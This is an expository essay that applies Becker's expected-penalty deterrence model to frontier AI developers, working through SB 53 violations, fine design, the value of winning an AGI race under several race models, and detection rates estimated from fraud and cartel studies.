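# Expected penalties and the deterrence of frontier AI developers

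## The expected-penalty model and how it reaches an AI developer

Deterrence theory, in economics, treats the decision to break a rule as a choice under risk, in which the rule-breaker expects a gain and faces a possible penalty. The economist Gary Becker gave the theory its modern form in 1968, and economists have since applied it to tax evasion, pollution, price-fixing and workplace safety. It also applies readily to a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), because following the rules takes money or time and a regulator will punish only some of the violations.

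### The developers and the rules they could break

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Several laws define them more precisely with a compute threshold, a set amount of computing power used in training. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers any entity that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes) with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Floating-point operations (FLOP) are single steps of arithmetic, and the total includes those used in later fine-tuning. Wharton lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of the firms covered. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator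 of AI* describes as those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Breaking SB 53 mostly means failing to disclose something or failing to keep a promise. A California Legislature analysis of the bill lists three violations by large developers: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a statement the law forbids, and departing from their own published safety framework. A developer that promised to test a model for dangerous abilities before release and skipped the test would be in breach. Hiding a critical safety incident is also a violation, because developers must report these within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*.

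SB 53 does not limit how much compute a company can use to train a model. Proposed international agreements on AI would, and under such an agreement a company could commit a third kind of violation by exceeding the limit. An international agreement binds governments, and it reaches companies through national law, when a government writes its commitment into a statute or licence condition and a domestic authority enforces it with penalties. The company's calculation is therefore much the same whether the rule began in a legislature or in a treaty.

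The gain in that calculation is how much better off the company is violating the rule than complying with it. If a safety test would take two months, the gain from skipping it is whatever the company earns by releasing two months earlier, not the whole value of the model or the company.

### Becker's condition

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. He wrote the expected utility as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction and U is the value the offender puts on each level of income. If an extra dollar is worth the same to the offender at every level of income, U drops out and the expected utility becomes Y − pf.

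For a company, let G be the gain from the violation, S the size of the sanction and p the chance that the authorities notice the violation, prove it, prosecute it and collect a penalty. The company violates when

G > p × S.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Suppose that skipping a required test is worth $100 million to a developer, and that the regulator detects half of all violations and collects a penalty for half of those, so that p is 0.25. Each dollar of the sanction then adds only 25 cents to the expected penalty, so the sanction must exceed $400 million to make compliance the better choice.

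Rearranging the same condition gives the break-even probability, G/S, which is the value of p at which a given sanction just cancels a given gain. This probability is very low in an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A firm under India's data-protection law saves 10 crore rupees (100 million rupees) a year by not complying, and risks a maximum penalty of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore. The break-even probability is 10/350, or about 0.029. The example assumes a 15 percent chance of a penalty, so the expected cost of violating is 52.5 crore, about five times the cost of complying, and the firm complies. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches is what limits deterrence, since the fines are already large.

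That conclusion depends on the gain being an ordinary compliance cost. If the gain rises to 1,000 crore and the penalties stay the same, the break-even probability becomes 2.9, above the maximum possible value of 1. When the sanction is smaller than the gain, even certain detection fails to deter, so hiring more inspectors does not help.

The simple condition also leaves out the option of following a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls "avoision" in its discussion of the European Union's AI Act. According to the paper, the cost of compliance, which some estimates put as high as €400,000 for certain systems, pushes firms to get around as much of the Act as they can, while the heavy fines push them to follow its wording. A higher sanction may therefore turn some open violations into avoision, which the regulator will count as compliance.

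### High fines in place of detection

If only the product p × S matters, a government can get the same deterrence from different combinations of p and S. Detection is expensive because it takes inspectors, auditors and prosecutors, while a fine costs society almost nothing because the money only changes hands. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is a p close to zero with a very high fine, since lowering p and raising the punishment in proportion saves enforcement costs without changing the number of offences. In the example above, a regulator that cut p from 0.25 to 0.01 could keep the same deterrence by raising the sanction from just over $400 million to just over $10 billion.

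This result is attractive to regulators of frontier AI because raising a maximum fine is easier than finding an unreported incident or a concealed training run, which takes technical staff and access to the company's systems. But the result rests on assumptions, some of which fit these companies badly.

Risk neutrality is perhaps the least troubling assumption. A risk-neutral company treats a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $100 million. Economists often assume large companies behave this way, because shareholders spread their risks over many firms. A founder who has staked everything on one model may not be risk neutral. In Becker's framework, an offender who likes risk responds more to a rise in p than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and he noted that people with judicial experience commonly report this pattern. Risk aversion makes a high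 fine a stronger deterrent, but Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, showed that the best fine may then lie below the maximum, because even a small chance of ruin makes risk-averse people worse off.

The offender must also be able to pay. Polinsky and Shavell cap the fine at the offender's wealth, so a $10 billion fine on a company with $2 billion is in effect a $2 billion fine. Becker concluded that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources.

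The condition G > p × S assumes that compliant companies are never fined. If a regulator sometimes fines them by mistake, compliance becomes less attractive. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, derive this formally for both mistaken acquittals and mistaken convictions. Here p counts only penalties actually paid, so it already accounts for mistaken acquittals. If q is the chance that a compliant company pays the same fine, a company violates when G exceeds (p − q) × S. With p at 0.25 and a sanction of $500 million, the expected penalty of $125 million deters a violation that would gain $100 million. If q is 0.05, violating adds only $100 million to the expected penalty, which no longer exceeds the gain. Mistaken fines are a concern for rules like the duty to follow one's own safety framework, where a regulator has to judge whether a company did enough. In a later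 lecture, Becker wrote that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people.

Finally, the model assumes that the offender pays at once, but companies can spend years in litigation, and a delayed fine deters less than an immediate one.

Becker, crediting the economist Evsey Domar, also mentioned that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. In that case p falls as S rises, and a legislature that multiplies the fine by ten gets less than ten times the deterrence.

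Detection does not have to be nearly certain to deter violations. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements between states rather than companies, contains an example in which a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. It adds the caution that a country that cheats anyway at that threshold still succeeds about 68 percent of the time. The same caution applies to companies. Deterrence works by influencing the decision to violate, so if the regulator has underestimated the gain and companies violate anyway, a p of 0.25 leaves three violations in four without a penalty.

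### Fines based on harm and fines based on gain

So far the aim has been to stop the violation, but in much of the economic theory of fines the aim is to stop only violations that do more harm than good.

Let h be the harm that a violation does to others. Polinsky and Shavell's standard formula sets the best fine at h/p, the harm divided by the probability of detection. The expected fine is then p × (h/p) = h, so the developer pays, on average, for the harm it does, and violates only when its gain is larger. In their framework this is the desired outcome, because social welfare counts the violator's gain along with everyone else's loss. If the violation that gains $100 million does $40 million of harm and p is 0.25, the fine is $160 million and the expected fine is $40 million. The developer goes ahead because it still expects to gain $60 million. A fine based on the gain would exceed G/p,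 here $400 million, and would stop the violation.

Polinsky and Shavell report that some writers, including George Stigler, have questioned whether a violator's gain should count at all. If it should not, more deterrence is desirable, possibly complete deterrence, and the harm formula sets the fine too low.

The two approaches stop the same violations whenever the harm exceeds the gain. If the harm in the example were $1 billion, the harm formula would give a fine of $4 billion, with an expected value of $1 billion, ten times the gain. Any fine between $400 million and $4 billion would deter the developer. Becker argued more generally that if enforcement cost nothing and every offence caused more harm than private gain, society would do best to set punishments high enough to eliminate all offences.

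Errors by the court weaken penalties based on the offender's gain more than penalties based on the harm. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives the example of an act that brings a gain of $1,000, which a court estimates at $950. A penalty equal to the estimated gain leaves the offender $50 ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty equal to the harm can still exceed the gain when the estimate is wrong, since even a poor estimate of a $200,000 harm will be far above $1,000. The paper also calculates the effect of errors for a million people whose gains and harms each varied between $1 and $100. An error of at most $1 in measuring each quantity reduced social welfare by 32 percent under gain-based liability and by less than 1 percent under harm-based liability. Raising the maximum error about harm to $25 reduced welfare under harm-based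 liability by only 4 percent.

The advantage is less clear for a frontier developer. A fine equal to a catastrophic harm would be far more than any company could pay, so in practice the company's assets limit the room for error. For cases where sanctions are costly to impose, Polinsky and Shavell suggest a fine equal to the estimated gain plus a margin large enough to deter even if the estimate is low. That rule seems to fit better here, provided somebody can estimate the gain and the result is divided by p.

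### Whether the harm exceeds any private gain

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk argue that the harm exceeds anything a company could gain, so the distinction between the two kinds of fine hardly matters. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Harm just above these thresholds is not obviously larger than what one of the largest technology companies could gain from a violation, so the argument depends on disasters much larger than the statutory minimum.

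The best argument against gain-based fines concerns probability. A developer that skips a test makes a disaster somewhat more likely, but does not by that act cause one. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish a sanction for the dangerous act, which should reflect the expected harm, from a sanction imposed only if harm occurs, which should reflect the actual harm. Suppose that skipping the test adds a 1 percent chance of $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, and with p at 0.25 the right fine for the act is $2 billion. That is large, but much easier to collect than $50 billion after a disaster. Now suppose the added chance is 0.01 percent. The expected harm is $5 million, the harm-based fine is $20 million, and a developer with $100 million to gain goes ahead, rightly on this view. A gain-based fine would stop it and forgo $95 million of net benefit. Opponents of gain-based fines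 can add that customers, patients and other companies gain from earlier or better models, so the net harm to others may be smaller still, or negative.

Becker addressed the same kind of dispute in antitrust. Most economists held that restraints of trade always do net harm, but Joseph Schumpeter and other critics held that some raise welfare. Becker thought fines equal to the harm made it unnecessary to settle the question in advance. If the majority was right, the fines would end the restraints, and if the critics were right, the useful restraints would continue and the fines would compensate society.

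Harm-based fines work less well for AI. A court can look back at what a cartel did to prices, but the harm from a skipped safety test is mostly a risk of something that has not happened, and estimates of that risk vary widely. A regulator would have to settle on one estimate to set the fine. If the worst outcomes include harm that no payment could repair, compensation is also worth little. The developer's gain can at least be estimated from its accounts, though the estimate may be disputed.

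The disagreement is also narrower than it may look. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against using tort liability (lawsuits for damages) to make frontier developers bear the costs they impose on others, but it accepts that any sound regime must make them bear those costs to some meaningful extent.

*The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow, 1992) finds that deterring everyone is often not worth the expense, even for acts that society would like to deter altogether, such as tax evasion. This finding applies most strongly when there are millions of potential offenders. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and watching each of them closely costs little compared with the harms at issue, if those harms are anywhere near as likely as people worried about them believe.

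### The full condition

For a rule that is meant to stop every violation, then, the sanction has to be measured against the gain, with corrections for what the authorities can collect and when. A developer complies when

p × min(S, A) ÷ (1 + r)^t > G.

Here min(S, A) is the smaller of the sanction S and the company's reachable assets A, the most that an authority or court can actually collect from it. The number of years between the violation and the payment is t, and r is the annual rate at which the company discounts future money. If the company has enough assets to cover S and pays immediately, the expression reduces to Becker's p × S. Where compliant companies risk wrongful fines, p − q replaces p.

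With these corrections, a violation that looked unprofitable can turn out to be profitable. In the earlier example, the gain is $100 million, and a p of 0.25 and a sanction of $500 million give an expected penalty of $125 million. If the company pays three years later and discounts at 10 percent, the expected penalty is worth about $94 million today, which is less than the gain. If the company pays immediately but the authorities can collect only $350 million, the expected penalty is $87.5 million, also less than the gain. With both corrections, it falls to about $66 million, roughly half of the original figure.

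The condition also assumes that G is an amount of money, which is true for a company that wants profit. If a developer's leaders want to reach advanced AI first for other reasons, the violation may have a value to them that doesn't appear in the company's accounts, and the same fine may deter the developer less than it would deter a rival with identical finances.

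## What a developer stands to gain from a violation

The examples so far set G, the gain from skipping a safety test, at $100 million to keep the arithmetic easy. For an ordinary rule, a regulator can use the company's costs to estimate the gain, as in the Indian data-protection case. But a frontier developer also competes for a position that could be worth far more than any cost of compliance, and most of the uncertainty about G comes from that competition.

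### The parts of the gain

For a frontier developer, G has several parts. Let Δw be the amount by which the violation raises the company's chance of winning the race, W what the company is worth if it wins, and L what it is worth if a rival wins. Let R be the extra revenue from releasing earlier, C the compliance costs saved, and K the company's own expected loss from any accident that the violation makes more likely. Then

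G = Δw × (W − L) + R + C − K.

Winning usually means building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The prize is W − L rather than W because a company that comes second still has customers and products. If the prize is $10 trillion, a violation that raises the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $100 billion, a thousand times the gain in the earlier examples. This is true even for a company that is unlikely to win, since going from 5 to 6 percent is worth as much as going from 50 to 51.

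In the economist Li Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent, compared with one third when all three are level. By the same formula, a lead of 18 days adds one percentage point to the lab's chance of winning, a one-month lead adds about 1.7 points, and a two-month lead adds about 3.4. Skipping a test that would have taken two months is worth about $340 billion. These numbers are illustrative, because Gan set the value of a head start so that three racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, and that half is itself an assumption. If a head start counted for half as much, the gain would also fall by about half.

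The other parts of G are smaller. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month more than the old one. If a successor will replace it on a fixed date, a two-month delay costs $2 billion. If a full year of sales starts two months later instead, the company loses only two months' return on the money, about $0.2 billion at 10 percent a year. Compliance costs are probably smaller too, since testing a model seems unlikely to cost tens of billions.

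K matters more. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys every lab's stake, and the winner's prize is three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. With a prize of $10 trillion, three evenly matched labs each have a stake worth about $6.7 trillion on average. If skipping the test adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the violator expects to lose about $70 billion, and its gain falls from $340 billion to about $270 billion. The gain disappears only when the added chance of catastrophe reaches about 5 percent. The other labs would each lose as much as the violator, and the public would lose more, but G does not include those losses.

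### How large the prize might be

Nobody can observe W − L directly, and a company's valuation doesn't measure it. The valuation is an average over the futures in which the company wins and those in which it loses. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion, it has a one in five chance of winning, and it would be worth $250 billion if it lost. It must then be worth $4 trillion if it wins, so the prize is $3.75 trillion, several times the valuation. A violation that raises the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $37.5 billion, less than 4 percent of the valuation. The valuation therefore understates the prize but overstates G for most violations.

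A developer's investment gives a loose lower bound on how much it values winning the AI race. A company that spends $100 billion on a one in three chance of winning, and expects nothing from that money if it loses, must value the prize at $300 billion or more. The $100 billion figure comes from an early plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for a supercomputer called Stargate, which *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) cites as a sign of the race. The bound would be lower if the company could still use the data centre to serve customers after losing. The company may also be willing to pay far more than it has to, in which case the prize is worth much more to it than the bound suggests.

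At the upper end, Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that AI could add up to $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. Most of that money would go to users of AI and their customers, so the estimate is a poor guide to the winning developer's gain unless we know what share the developer would keep.

Company leaders' statements are more about competitive position than money. Abraham and colleagues report that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, saying this was necessary to win the AGI race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an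 enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. If the two men meant what they said, they fear falling behind, and the gain from a violation depends heavily on what they expect others to do.

### What a winner could keep

At a 10 percent discount rate, a permanent income of $1 trillion a year is worth $10 trillion today. If AI adds $20 trillion a year to the world economy, roughly the middle of the 2023 range, the $10 trillion prize in the example requires the winner to keep 5 percent of that amount every year, forever, and to keep it only because it came first. The table shows what happens to G when the share is smaller or when rivals catch up after a year. The last column uses Gan's 3.4 points for a two-month lead.

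| What the winner keeps | Prize | Gain from one percentage point | Gain from a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, permanently | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $340 billion |
| 1 percent, permanently | $2 trillion | $20 billion | $68 billion |
| 5 percent, for one year | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $34 billion |
| 1 percent, for one year | $0.2 trillion | $2 billion | $7 billion |

The top of the range is fifty times the bottom. Changing either assumption can cut the developer's gain by three-quarters or more, and neither assumption is easy to check beforehand.

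Competition reduces the share of a system's value that its developer keeps. If several companies sell systems of nearly the same quality, each has to lower its price, and more of the value goes to customers. Gan notes that customers can switch to a later model, so being first may help a lab without determining who leads.

Followers can also catch up by copying. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without paying its developer. Gan analyses an idealised case in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. No lab can then get ahead, so Δw is zero and the prize has no effect on conduct, however large it is. Real releases come late and leave things out. If findings reach rivals after six months, a lab can still be six months ahead, which in Gan's formula adds about 11 percentage points to its chance of winning, compared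 with 22 for a full year.

Moving first may even be a disadvantage, since a lagging developer can benefit from the leader's work. Abraham and colleagues list this among the possibilities that would change their results. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also wait too long in order to learn from their rivals' experiments. A firm that prefers to wait loses nothing under a rule that imposes a delay, so its G is zero or negative.

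The best argument that the gain could be large and lasting is that AI might help its owner stay ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND report, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between two economies thousands of times, varying how fast technology spreads, how quickly investment responds and how tightly hardware limits deployment. The runs fell into two groups. In one group, imitation and slow investment eroded the early lead. In the other, a modest lead grew until the follower could not recover. This did not require AI that improves itself, because wider use of AI produced experience that made the systems better and income that paid for more hardware.

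Sytsma's model concerns economic blocs, and it assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. A lead between companies is probably harder to keep than a lead between economies, since staff can move to a rival and customers can change supplier. Tan sets the second mover's payoff at about zero, assuming that AGI would give the first of two states military, political and economic dominance. A private company that came near such dominance would surely attract its own government's attention and could not count on keeping the proceeds. For companies, the one-year rows of the table seem a more reasonable starting point than the $10 trillion row, though nobody has evidence that rules out the $10 trillion figure.

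### Models of the race

The size of the prize matters, and so does how much safety a competitor will give up for a better chance of winning it. Race models address the second factor.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest of the models discussed here. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is what the paper calls enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity is the share of the winner's value that a loser misses, so it corresponds to W − L in the terms used above.

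Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. Against this, the team runs an added risk ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The two sides balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least as large as en. With three teams, μ equal to 1 and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is two thirds. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level. So does doubling μ, which makes skill count for more relative to risk-taking.

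Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes disaster more likely. In the example with three teams, the chance of disaster rises from 67 to 75 percent when each team learns its own capability, and stays at 75 percent when every team knows everyone's. The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other, so the result may not fully apply to companies that watch each other for years.

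Abraham and colleagues reduced the race to a choice between two strategies, a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Their players are two countries, but the structure fits two companies if one reads the payoffs as company values. If both choose the same pace, each wins half of the time. If only one accelerates, the slower player still wins with probability x, which is below one half. When either player accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. Taking the difference between accelerating and holding back gives

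(0.5 − x) × (W − L) − c if the rival holds back, and

(0.5 − x) × (W − L) if the rival accelerates.

The cost c drops out of the second line because a reckless rival has already created the risk. If the prize is $10 trillion and x is 0.4, the first term is $1 trillion. If c is $0.4 trillion, accelerating gains $0.6 trillion against a cautious rival and $1 trillion against a reckless one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players accelerate although both would do better if neither did. If c is $1.5 trillion, accelerating loses $0.5 trillion against a cautious rival but still gains $1 trillion against a reckless one. There are then two stable outcomes, one where both players hold back and one where both accelerate.

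The RAND report also has a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the players earn interim returns until it does. Holding back is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose accelerating gains $0.6 trillion and each player commits to one strategy until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, both players will hold back only if doing so earns at least $67 billion more per round than accelerating alone. At 50 percent, the figure is $600 billion. But interim returns are unlikely to favour caution at all, since a company that releases earlier usually earns more in the meantime. On this account, G grows as companies come to believe that AGI is near.

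*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, the industry moves resources from safety to speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

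A firm can do better by staying in a race even when it expects to end up worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose success is worth $10 trillion to the winner, there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe whoever wins, and a catastrophe would cost each firm and the people behind it, taken together, the equivalent of $50 trillion. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose $2 trillion (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2). If one of three equally matched firms quits while the others continue, it still faces the 20 percent chance of catastrophe and expects to lose $10 trillion. If it stays, its one in three chance of winning cuts that expected loss by $2.7 trillion, to $7.3 trillion. Wioletta Dziuda described the firms' reasoning this way to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school: "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

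The $50 trillion has no effect on the decision, because the firm bears it either way. Tan derives the same cancellation for two states and calls the resulting range of investments the "suicide region". According to Tan, even a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not stop the race, because it would leave the prize intact. A large enough loss would stop the race if it fell on the player who deploys and not on the one who waits. A fine falls this way, so it may deter more than a far worse catastrophe that both players share.

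In the Chicago result, a strongly negative value for a firm makes sense only if its leaders count harm to themselves and to others, because a company that can lose only its own assets doesn't face a $50 trillion loss. If a firm cares only about profit, the catastrophe term is smaller and racing looks even better.

The models differ on whether more rivals make each firm more reckless. Adding rivals has this effect in the Chicago model, and usually in that of Armstrong and colleagues. Gan measures recklessness by how much one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated risk of catastrophe before a lab accepts the delay. The required reduction is 5.0 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. But Gan also considers a version in which each additional lab brings its own fixed amount of danger. In that version, labs can slow down as their number grows, although the total risk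 still rises in the cases calculated. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the three economists who wrote the Chicago paper, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further players reduce recklessness.

### When rivals comply and when they cheat

A company deciding whether to break a rule rarely knows whether its rivals are keeping it. The two lines from the RAND model can be combined. If a company believes that its rival will cheat with probability y, its gain from cheating is

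(0.5 − x) × (W − L) − (1 − y) × c.

With the $10 trillion prize and c at $1.5 trillion, the gain is negative when y is below one third. Above that, the company cheats even if it would prefer that nobody did. An expected penalty of $250 billion raises the threshold from one third to one half. A penalty that applies to everyone also lowers y, because each company has more reason to believe that the others will comply. Bueno de Mesquita similarly told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace.

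G can remain positive even when a rule binds every developer. The catastrophe term shrinks the gain when rivals comply, but the contest term may do the opposite. By Gan's formula, a lab that cheats its way to a one-year lead over two compliant rivals raises its chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent, a gain of 22 points. If both rivals have cheated and gained a year, a compliant lab has a 17 percent chance, and cheating too brings it back to 33 percent, a gain of only 16 points. Rivals' compliance therefore lowers G on balance only if the catastrophe term outweighs this difference.

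A common rule removes the competitive disadvantage of complying. If every lab spends two months on the same test, their relative positions stay the same, and Gan's formula gives each the same chance of winning as before. In Gan's calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research that serves the labs' joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. These figures depend on assumed inputs, and the 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At the slower pace, each lab would still gain by secretly speeding up, so the common rule needs enforcement.

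Voluntary restraint does less to slow the race. UChicago Harris reports that when one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course, its competitors should slow down too. Gan is less optimistic. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a small act of restraint, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and in the baseline they do neither. Larger restraint makes them slow down, but only part of the way. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not limit speed. Gan concludes that within the model the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

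How quickly rivals find out about a violation also affects its value. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms raise the risk of disaster by advancing the technology. When the risk is high relative to the profit from advancing further, each wants to stop only if the other stops too. If they see each other's decisions at once, they stop. If they learn of them slowly enough, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster becomes certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can speed up, slow down and resume. In this model, when new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a longer delay makes breaking away more attractive, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

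Armstrong and colleagues find that information raises the danger when each team has only one move to make, because knowing that a rival is close behind tempts a team to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other's moves, information makes a secret lead shorter and less valuable. Frontier developers seem closer to the second case, since they release models repeatedly and can change course between releases. In Gan's numbers, each month that a lab conceals a violation and keeps working adds at least 1.7 percentage points to its chance of winning, until that chance reaches 50%. With a $1 trillion prize, that is worth at least $17 billion a month.

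## The chance that a violation ends in a penalty

A lab that hides a violation for a month gains a month's lead and may also escape the penalty altogether. The condition G > p × S accounts for possible escape through p, the chance that a violation ends in a penalty the lab actually pays. The examples so far use p = 0.25, a figure that needs some support.

### Five links

A violation ends in a penalty only if someone notices that something happened, someone identifies the firm responsible, an investigator proves that the firm broke a rule, an authority with jurisdiction brings a case, and the firm pays. The probability of a penalty, p, is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If each probability is 0.8, p is about 0.33. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin breaks the certainty of criminal punishment into a similar chain,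 from apprehension through prosecution and conviction to the sentence.

Because the probabilities of the links multiply, a regulator gains most by improving the weakest link. Suppose the chance of noticing a violation is 0.2 and each of the other four links has a probability of 0.95, so p is 0.16. Raising the other four probabilities to 1 would increase p only to 0.2, while doubling the chance of noticing would increase it to 0.33.

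The main obstacle to a penalty depends on the violation. If a developer fails to publish its safety framework, anyone can see that it is missing, and the main doubt is whether the authority will act. If it skips a promised test, perhaps only its own staff know, so the violation is hard to detect and to prove. With invented but plausible numbers, the probability of a penalty, p, might be about 0.5 for the missing framework and 0.05 for the skipped test. To deter a gain of $100 million, the sanction would then have to exceed $200 million in the first case and $2 billion in the second.

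A company can escape a penalty even after its violation is detected and traced to it, because the regulator may lack jurisdiction. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, study distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. They recount that Anthropic accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude on an industrial scale. Although Anthropic had noticed the conduct and named the firms, an American regulator has little to enforce, because the firms are Chinese and the rule they allegedly broke was in Anthropic's terms of service.

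### Detection rates for fraud and cartels

Detection rates are hard to measure because nobody can count the violations that stay hidden. For corporate fraud, the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen makes an estimate possible. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, when the accounting scandal at its client Enron broke. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the books carefully, as did journalists and short sellers. If this scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, and these clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, then the share of fraud that ordinary scrutiny catches is the rate at which fraud surfaced at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients.

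The comparison covers 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies, and counts frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The ratio is 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for accounting restatements that went beyond clerical error, 0.47 for frauds that led to shareholder class actions and 0.52 for those that led to Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement releases. The best single estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The true detection rate is probably lower, because some frauds must have gone undetected despite the extra scrutiny. The assumption that Andersen's clients were ordinary companies looks sound, because they showed no more signs of manipulated accounts than other companies in 1998–2000, and the difference in exposed fraud disappeared in 2004–2006.

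Companies settled most of these allegations before any verdict, so the 0.33 covers only the early steps from violation to penalty. If the last two steps have a probability of 0.8 each, p falls to 0.21.

Research on cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices, estimates the annual rate at which the authorities detect them. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) reviews the main estimates and adds one of 10.7 percent for Spain. It follows a method that the economists Bryant and Eckard used in 1991, which infers the rate of detection from how long known cartels lasted. The model assumes that a cartel ends only when the authorities detect it, so shorter durations imply faster detection. It also assumes that durations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/λ, where λ is the annual rate of detection. The Spanish estimate therefore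 implies that cartels last about nine years on average.

| Cartels | Method | Chance of detection in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1961–1988 | Duration of known cartels | 13–17% |
| European Union, 1969–2007 | Duration of known cartels | about 13% |
| Spain, 2011–2018 | Duration of known cartels | 10.7% |
| European Union, 1985–2009 | Repeat captures of the same firms | mostly 10–20% |
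| United States, 1970–2009 | Statistical model of detection and sanction together | 9–23% |

The estimate in the fourth row uses a technique from ecology, in which biologists trap animals, mark them, release them and see how many they catch again. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, treats a firm that the European Commission has caught in a cartel as a marked animal. Let φ be the chance that a firm remains in the population from one year to the next, and p the chance that the Commission catches it in a given year. The probability that a firm caught in year 1 remains in the population, is missed in year 2, remains again and is caught in year 3 is φ(1 − p)φp. Ormosi chooses the values of φ and p that make the record of catches most likely, and concludes that the authorities discover less than a fifth of all cartels. Ormosi describes the data for the published version as covering 588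 firms.

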